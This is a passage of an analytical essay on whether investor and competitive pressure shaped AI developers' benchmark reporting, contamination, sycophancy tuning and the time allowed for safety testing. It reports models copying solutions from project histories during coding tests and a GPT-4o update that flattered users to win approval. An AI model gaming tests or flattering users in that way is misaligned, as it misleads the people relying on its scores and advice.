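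LMArena said that Meta should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta had disclosed the difference only in a three-word phrase that few readers would have understood. This is an unusual form of selective reporting, because Meta published a true score for a model that the public could not get.

The standard version was a decent model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research institute was tracking at the time. The Decoder also warns against reading too much into 32nd place, because score differences were often marginal and some old models ranked above popular newer ones.

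A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Mark Zuckerberg*) that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could reach the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. He explained that Meta had found that optimising too much for leaderboards led it away from what users of its own products wanted. This is a good reason for releasing the untuned version, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised the other version's score.

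According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If he is right, the selection went beyond LMArena. But LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to start his own company. His account is therefore weaker evidence than LMArena's published comparisons, though the two are consistent.

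### Pressure from investors, rivals and inside Meta

News reports from the time only loosely link Llama 4 to investors. Jaiswal (2025), in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, notes that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year while investors were pressing big technology companies to show returns. In May, Quartz wrote that Meta needed to signal progress to Wall Street with Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Both describe pressure on the company as a whole, but neither reports that anyone chose the experimental version to please shareholders.

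The evidence of pressure from rivals is more specific. In January 2025 Meta set up four "war rooms" to respond to DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2025), which cites The Information. Meta's head of AI infrastructure had reportedly warned colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform the next Llama. This doesn't rule out pressure from investors, who were also watching DeepSeek, but Meta's engineers would have had a reason to want a high score even if the share price had not mattered.

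Scores also mattered inside Meta. Jaiswal cites a report that the company delayed Llama 4 because the model had missed internal targets on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and math. A team that is late and below target has a strong reason to show its managers a good result. LeCun's account supports this explanation, since he said Zuckerberg was "really upset" about the results and lost confidence in everyone involved. An executive who had ordered the selection to impress investors would probably not have reacted this way, unless he was mainly upset that outsiders had noticed.

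Pressure from investors alone doesn't easily explain how many private variants each company tested, either. In Stein's model, distortion is greatest at companies that will soon need to sell shares. But Meta, Google and Amazon did the most private testing in Singh and colleagues' records, and all three could pay for AI from their existing businesses. OpenAI and xAI depended on outside investors, yet by Arena's figures they tested only about three to five models each.

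This comparison is only weak evidence against investor influence. It covers three months, large companies may have more models to test, and their executives and engineers also own shares. None of the leaderboard data shows why a developer entered a variant or withheld its score, because a company trying to attract investors would leave the same records as one trying to attract customers. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need internal messages about the choice, or several years of test counts to compare with the dates of funding rounds and share sales.

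### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

Developers have even more freedom when they run the tests themselves. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, while rival models solved about 2%. Few people knew until that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

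Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and had access to the questions and answers, except for the answers to 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. An Epoch director apologised, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch also admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

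OpenAI paid for a test, kept its role secret, and then used the result in its marketing. This does not show that the company trained o3 on the problems.

In April 2025, when o3 became available to the public, Epoch tested it and measured about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed since December. OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch's used 290. The larger set alone probably can't explain the drop from the December score. Ten percent of 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if Epoch's set included all 180 of OpenAI's problems and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's test.

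The rest of the gap probably comes from computing power and changes to the model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI got the 25% figure by letting the model use much more computing time per problem. It also quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version and found that the public o3 was a different model that used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had made the public version faster and cheaper.

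OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score that matched Epoch's later measurement, and its head of research mentioned the "aggressive" computing settings in the livestream. But people remembered the 25%, and nobody outside the company could check what an ordinary user would get until o3 came out four months later. During those months, SoftBank announced its commitment of up to $40 billion. There is no evidence that SoftBank relied on the score, and OpenAI raised money so often that almost any announcement would have come shortly before a round.

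### Comparison charts and faulty questions

A developer can also choose how to present its rivals' results. In February 2025, critics accused xAI of publishing misleading charts for Grok 3, a dispute that Business Ghana mentions alongside those over o3 and Llama 4. One chart of mathematics competition results included a score for Grok 3 based on its most common answer to each problem in 64 attempts, but left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's o3-mini.

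The number of attempts can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and spreads its wrong answers over many different numbers. It fails most single attempts, but after 64 attempts the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one. Both results are accurate, so a reader can be misled only by comparing one model's 64-attempt result with another's single-attempt result.

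The best-documented disputes of this kind date from 2025. A different difficulty arose on June 12, 2026, when Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable, so a chart that mixes them could mislead readers even if its makers did not intend to flatter anyone.

Selection may be more serious for safety tests, because companies often rely on one set of tests and publish another. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five safety benchmark developers. Those in industry said their companies made safety decisions using internal tests, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks. One of them thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as public relations. Five interviews can't show how common this is, and the publicity could be aimed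 at customers or regulators as easily as at investors.

### Who pays the testers

Many of the organisations that measure models also depend on investors or on the developers they test. LMArena became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million from venture investors that May. It now has a valuation to maintain, and it needs the leading developers to keep entering their models. They might leave if it published every private score.

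Scale AI has closer links to developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses Scale's leaderboards as an example of private evaluation, in which the tester hides some or all of the process. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so it ranks the work of its own customers. In June 2025 Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as part of a $14 billion deal.

Epoch AI accepted funding from OpenAI for FrontierMath, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch offers the answer-checking programs to anyone who pays a fee and promises not to give any company exclusive access, according to its *FrontierMath* page. This reduces the risk of favouritism, but Epoch still receives income from companies whose models it tests.

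These conflicts are more likely to affect the rules, such as how many private variants a developer may enter, than the scoring of any one model. They don't mean that the testers falsify results. Epoch published the 10% score for o3 although OpenAI was its client, and LMArena publicly criticised Meta.

### Good reasons for choosing, and outside checks

No developer can publish every result, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and a company tests many versions of a model that it never intends to release. Old benchmarks also stop being useful when most models score close to 100%, which is called *saturation*. A developer that replaces a saturated test with a harder one may be giving readers better information, even if its own model does well on the new test.

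Different products also need different tests. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta cared more about quick answers in its consumer apps than about the best possible mathematics score from a model that may take half a minute to respond. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, has good reason to emphasise programming. The choice becomes misleading when a developer picks its tests after seeing the results, which readers can rarely detect, or when it reports scores from a model or setting that its customers can't use.

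Outside testers now check many of the claims. *About FrontierMath* says that Epoch AI typically tests flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of release. Such testers use the same settings for every model and have less reason to inflate any model's score, but their choices also affect the results. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting answers in the form "The best answer is A", the score of Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 on its index, although the model had not changed.

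Independent tests also limit how long a flattering score can mislead investors. LMArena took about a week to publish a lower ranking for Llama 4, whose standard version anyone could download. For o3, a lower independent score took about four months to appear because OpenAI had announced its own score so long before releasing the model. A developer therefore benefits most from an unrepresentative score if it announces the score well before outsiders can use the model.

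## Retesting models to detect tuning for the score

Outside testers can catch a developer that advertises a score its public model can't reach. But a model may reach its advertised score and still be less capable than the score suggests, because its training prepared it for that test. To detect this, researchers change one thing, such as the questions or how much each model has been trained for the test, and measure how much the score changes.

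### Leaked answers, practice and skill

Training can raise a benchmark score in three ways. The training data may contain the benchmark's questions or answers (*contamination*), which the model can then reproduce. Training may have made the model better at the task format, for example through thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Or it may have improved the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, such as arithmetic or programming.

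Contamination alone can make a weak model look good. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, got strong leaderboard scores after deliberate training on public test sets, without any broader improvement in ability.

A developer that did this and presented the score as a sign of ability would be deceiving its readers. Contamination can also be accidental, because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are public. Training a model on the test's format is even less blameworthy. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls it "not a malpractice", since a model that has learned to answer questions properly is more useful. It misleads readers only when they compare a model that has practised the format with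 one that hasn't and attribute the whole difference to ability.

### Fresh questions and altered tasks

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions that match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers working for Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, which the company kept private.

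A lower score on the new problems is evidence of contamination only if they are no harder than the old ones. The team therefore matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, then tested whether the two sets were comparable. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than guessing (20%). Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, against 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and another model that came out before GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

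Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old questions, which suggests they had partly memorised those questions. These models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

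A model whose score doesn't drop may still have been trained on leaked questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company removed leaked questions for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has seen the old ones.

More recent studies alter existing tasks, which takes less work than writing new ones. The MaxxBench benchmark slightly changes the requirements or starting code of programming tasks so that a memorised solution no longer works. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models on 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 percentage points lower on the altered tasks than on the originals, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 15.8 points lower.

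With 89 tasks, each drop could have a standard error of up to about 7.5 points, so its exact size is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain both drops. Some of the fall could come from alterations that made the tasks harder. There is also more direct evidence of contamination in the study. *Base models*, which have had the main training run but no fine-tuning, reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

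### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a problem published after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. Researchers can therefore compare its scores on older and newer problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an early result from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, in which models from DeepSeek and OpenAI did worse on programming exercises published after their cutoffs.

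This comparison is misleading if the newer problems are harder. Suppose a model solves 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, whatever their age. If 70% of the old problems are easy but only 30% of the new ones are, its score falls from 48% to 32% without any contamination.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) avoids this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. Its 40 tasks ask AI agents to rediscover published research findings, and the scores, out of 100, reflect how well an agent's conclusions match the original ones:

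| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.6 | 42.1 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Medium | 28.7 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 12.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Neither model did consistently better on the older tasks. But with so few tasks in each group, some of these averages are uncertain by more than 20 points, which could hide a moderate effect.

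*InteractBench* (2026), a competitive programming benchmark, found a similar result with a larger set of models. The average score of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, didn't fall suddenly as the benchmark dropped older problems year by year. This counts against a large leak from any one period, though a leak spread evenly over the years would also produce a smooth curve. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) cautions that detecting a leak through a date comparison doesn't measure how much the leak inflated the score.

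### Giving every model the same practice

Fresh questions can't separate practice from skill, because a model that has practised a format does better on new questions in that format too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same practice before testing it. They studied 56 base models on GSM8k and on MMLU, which is a multiple-choice test, using roughly this equation:

accuracy = score from guessing + α × log(training computation above a threshold) + θ × newer

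Here "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same amount of computation. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k. After the team fine-tuned all the models on the same relevant questions, θ fell to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

The newer models' lead therefore seems to have come mostly from training on questions like those in the test. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned some of the older models on similar questions. They scored 9 and 22 points higher than the same models without that training, and those leads also disappeared once both groups had been trained on such questions.

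Another experiment suggests that leaked answers were not the main cause. Testers normally score two further benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, by checking which possible answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear lead in this format, but a large lead appeared when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

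A successor study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between benchmarks using *Kendall's τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of pairs before and 88% after. Uneven practice thus gives a developer more chances to find a benchmark on which its model leads.

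For many benchmarks, no suitable practice questions exist. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, instead have the model practise on the benchmark itself without seeing the answers. The model first trains on a single solved example. It then attempts the other questions many times, and the training rewards it for giving its own most common answer. In published results, fine-tuned versions of a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, led the base model by an average of 27 points, and this practice almost eliminated the gap. DeepSeek's version, which had learned from a stronger model's output, stayed ahead, and Wang and Heckel think that training did improve its reasoning.

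Customers may not care whether a model's lead comes from practice, since they want one that works without further training. The method is also hard to apply to the most valuable companies' products, because researchers need to be able to train a model themselves. These studies therefore use open-weight models, most of them small, and can't show how much of a leading closed model's score comes from practice.

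### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard programming benchmark in launch announcements. In each of its 500 tasks, which come from public software projects, a model must fix a reported problem without seeing the tests that will check its work. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

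One problem was that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one case the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned.

Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most 84%. The record was 80.9% at the time, but by September 2026 it had reached 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. A model with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the original fixes, or models may have become good at guessing what the tests required, in which case OpenAI was too pessimistic in calling such tasks extremely difficult or impossible.

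The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from another fix, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task from little more than its ID. GPT-5 could see the correct fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this.

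These examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 they recalled or how many points this added. *BenchChecker* (2026) suggests that the effect on recent scores was small. Removing contamination changed the success rate by 42.5% for models from 2023 but only 5.2% for those from 2025. OpenAI's complaint about faulty tests is therefore better supported than its conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

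OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass, so not all of them lower scores. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable as written.

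Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' own histories during the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings for this reason. A model needs no special training to do this, so a search of the training data would miss it.

OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified covered its own models and came the month before its $122 billion funding round, so the company doesn't seem to have been protecting every flattering score for investors. But a developer loses little by giving up a benchmark on which leading models score about the same.

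### Why retesting rarely reveals a motive

Researchers who find contamination usually can't tell whether it was deliberate. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that most developers don't publish how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that outsiders can't measure the overlap without access to the data.

A developer that deliberately tunes a model for a score may be trying to attract customers rather than investors. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies also use coding scores to decide which tools to buy. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaned-up set of tasks. That would help both customers and investors, but it would not show which of them a developer was tuning for.

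Comparing companies gives little support to the idea that investors are the main cause. In the GSM1k study, Microsoft's Phi models did worse on fresh questions than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Microsoft could pay for AI from its other businesses and the other two needed outside money. In 2026, the model from DeepSeek, which had grown without venture investors, lost almost as much on altered tasks as Kimi, from the venture-backed start-up Moonshot. Differences in the models' general ability could explain some of this, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

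### Tuning ChatGPT for users' approval

Investors also watch how many people use a product and how often they return, and developers can tune models to raise these figures too. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Like the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for Arena's voters, the updated model was very good at winning people's approval. It was also *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their ideas regardless of merit.

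OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

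OpenAI made many versions of the update and tried the most promising ones on small groups of users. A version called HH won. Four employees told the *New York Times* that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it seemed off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no formal sycophancy test in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the company could measure return visits but had no comparable measure of flattery. It launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and has since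 called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

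Altman acknowledged that the restored version, from March, was also too flattering. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Daily users and the company's valuation

People don't always benefit from using a chatbot more. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes.

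In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and was more likely to challenge delusions. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

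This is strong evidence that OpenAI cared about growth, but the evidence that it did so for investors is weaker. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, and The Decoder connects the user target to OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. These are the journalists' interpretations, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but their article quotes none of them saying that OpenAI released HH or set the target to please investors. Turley's explanation was competition, which he called the greatest pressure the company had ever faced.

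OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That is a fair reason to track return visits, but HH had also done well on that measure.

The timing isn't clear evidence of investor influence either. SoftBank had promised its money before HH came out, on a condition about OpenAI's legal form, not its user numbers. OpenAI also gave up some popularity when it withdrew HH and again when it made GPT-5 less flattering. In early 2026 it went ahead with plans to retire GPT-4o altogether, despite protests from the model's remaining fans. By then, according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, so the decision put little of the company's growth at risk.

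## Release dates and the time allowed for safety testing

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, people inside the company argued over the launch date because it left so little time for testing. Investors could weaken safety in this way without ever raising the subject, if an upcoming funding round or stock listing leads a company to release a model before its testers are ready. Outsiders can see the release date, but they seldom know how long the tests took or why the company chose that date.

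### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July a *Washington Post* investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. GPT-4o was the first big model to go through the company's new safety process, the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

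OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was long enough to complete them. The team had spent the previous few weeks rehearsing and had evaluators ready in several cities. The company also held back some multimedia features for more safety work. OpenAI said in a safety update that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks.

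The team also planned to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, but it also protected the launch date, because OpenAI could still launch on time after a bad result. Staff expected the model to pass, and the investigation doesn't report that the tests missed a danger.

None of the people quoted explained why OpenAI's leaders chose that date. One obvious possible reason is that launching the day before Google's conference would draw attention away from Google. Investors are a less likely reason, because OpenAI's next known funding round closed almost five months later, although talks with them may have started well before that. Jan Leike, who co-led another safety team and resigned days after the launch, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint describes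 a company in a hurry to sell products, but it isn't evidence of whom the company was trying to please.

### From months to days

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that test periods had become much shorter. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a fall from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the eight people who spoke to the *Financial Times* also described less thorough tests with fewer resources.

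The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 was a new generation of model, while many later releases were upgrades whose risks OpenAI already partly knew. Automated tests can also do in hours what once took people weeks. But automation wouldn't explain why a current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless". When another journalist asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's recently updated Preparedness Framework, which didn't establish how long the tests had taken.

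All the summaries mention competition, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. The report also appeared less than two weeks after SoftBank announced its commitment of up to $40 billion to OpenAI. Between 2023 and 2025 OpenAI's rivals multiplied while its funding rounds grew, so competition and pressure from investors would explain a gradual decline in testing time equally well. A sudden change would be more useful for telling the two explanations apart.

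### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 was closer to a sudden change. Google released that model in November 2025, and on December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to Fortune (2025), which cites The Information. He moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including the company's advertising plans. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

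OpenAI executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Google's model, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) reports that companies such as Shopify and Zoom had been trying the model for several weeks. This supports part of OpenAI's account, because the company must have finished the model before the code red memo.

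The memo could still have moved the date. *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes The Verge's sources, who said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December but brought the release forward because of competitors. They expected the release on December 9, and it came two days later, so they seem to have been well informed. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*, some employees reportedly asked for a delay to improve the model, not to test its safety. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, but she didn't say how long the safety tests had lasted.

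Competition from rivals is the better-documented cause here. Keegan also suggests a financial cause in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*: Altman may have feared that a less popular ChatGPT couldn't earn enough to pay for OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of deals. This is Keegan's interpretation, but it is plausible. A company that has promised suppliers so much money can't afford to lose customers, and if it loses them, it will need investors more.

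OpenAI postponed advertising, a new source of revenue, to protect the quality of its product. This is slight evidence that it was trying to keep its users, whether for their own sake or because investors count them, rather than to improve its next set of accounts. SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion two weeks after the release of GPT-5.2, but that payment depended on OpenAI's legal form, which the company had settled in October.

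### Launches near the 2026 listings

The SpaceX and Anthropic listings should be better tests, because both companies knew roughly when they would sell shares and had a strong reason to look impressive then.

SpaceX doesn't seem to have rushed out a model for its listing. It priced its shares on June 11 and began trading the next day (Wheatley, *After raising record $75B in IPO, Elon Musk's SpaceX pops 20%*, 2026). On June 9, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that a new version of Grok, xAI's model, had finished training and should come out in mid-June. But PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) says Grok 4.5 would reach the public on July 9, after a beta test. These may be different models, since Tech Times calls its model V9-Medium. If they are the same, the company let the release slip by several weeks when a launch would have most helped it sell shares.

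The news that training had finished may have been enough for investors, though. It reached them just before they bought, and promising a release is easier than delivering one. By July the company was talking about its rivals. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model built with Cursor, a maker of programming tools, to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

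Anthropic's dates fit the investor explanation better. It launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, eight days after announcing its draft filing. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says the company wanted to release the model "both safely and quickly", so it made the safeguards stricter than necessary, knowing they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards passed certain questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Speed evidently affected what customers got, but the announcement doesn't connect the speed of the release with the planned listing.

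The gap was even smaller in November. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, one day before it began its *roadshow* (Anthropic, 2026), the meetings in which executives present a company to possible shareholders before the share price is set. Its prospectus had become public on October 26, when investors expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, down from $2 trillion in August, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026).

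Executives could therefore start those meetings with a new model and a striking list of achievements, and a company that wanted to impress investors would choose a release date like this one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

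The launch also benefited customers, since the new model was up to 30% faster than the previous version and cost $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), compared with $10 for Fable 5 in June. Investors might like the extra sales from a price cut but worry about profit margins. The roadshow announcement covers only the share sale, not the model. No one has reported that Anthropic shortened the tests or moved the launch to suit the listing. It could equally have planned the roadshow around the launch, which could help sell the shares without reducing the time for testing.

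| Release | Nearby funding or listing event | Nearby rival launch or event | Known testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 14, 2023 | Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment, 50 days earlier | First Claude, same day | About six months |
| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | $6.6 billion round, almost five months later | Google's conference, next day | One week for catastrophic-risk tests |
| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | SoftBank's $22.5 billion payment, 15 days later | Gemini 3, about three weeks earlier | Several weeks with customers; safety tests unknown |
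| Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | Draft filing, eight days earlier | New Grok, then expected within days | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5, due July 9, 2026 | SpaceX's first day of trading, 27 days earlier | Claude Fable 5, 30 days earlier | Unknown, but included a beta test |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | Anthropic's roadshow, next day | Not established | Unknown |

GPT-4 was tested for six months, by far the longest known testing time, even though Microsoft invested during that period and a rival launched on the same day as GPT-4. Investment and competition therefore don't always lead to short tests.

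### How often dates coincide by chance

Developers now raise money and release models so often that many releases would fall close to a financing event even if the two were unrelated. OpenAI had at least six financing events between October 2025 and September 2026: its recapitalization, SoftBank's December payment, new investments in February, the March round, the draft filing in June and the search for more money in September. A window of two weeks on either side of each event covers 29 days, so the six windows together cover 174 days, or 48% of the year.

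A model released on a random day would therefore have a 48% chance of being "near" a financing event. If the company released seven models on random days, the chance that at least one would be near an event would be 99% (1 − 0.52⁷). Seven releases is not many, since by early May 2025 OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o alone in less than a year.

A one-day gap like Anthropic's is less common, but someone who checks enough dates will find one. With six events and seven randomly timed releases in a year, the chance that at least one release falls within a day of an event is about 30%. If a researcher had named the roadshow in advance as the event that mattered, the chance would have been only about 6%. The timing of Anthropic's launch is suggestive, especially as the roadshow was unusually important, but one case picked out afterwards can't establish a pattern.

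A better test would compare the actual gaps with the gaps that chance would produce:

1. Before looking at the releases, list every funding round, employee share sale and listing at several developers.
2. For each model, count the days from its release to the company's next event, and take the average.
3. Move all of a company's release dates forwards or backwards by the same random number of days. Dates that run past the end of the period start again at the beginning.
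4. Calculate the new average, and repeat this thousands of times.

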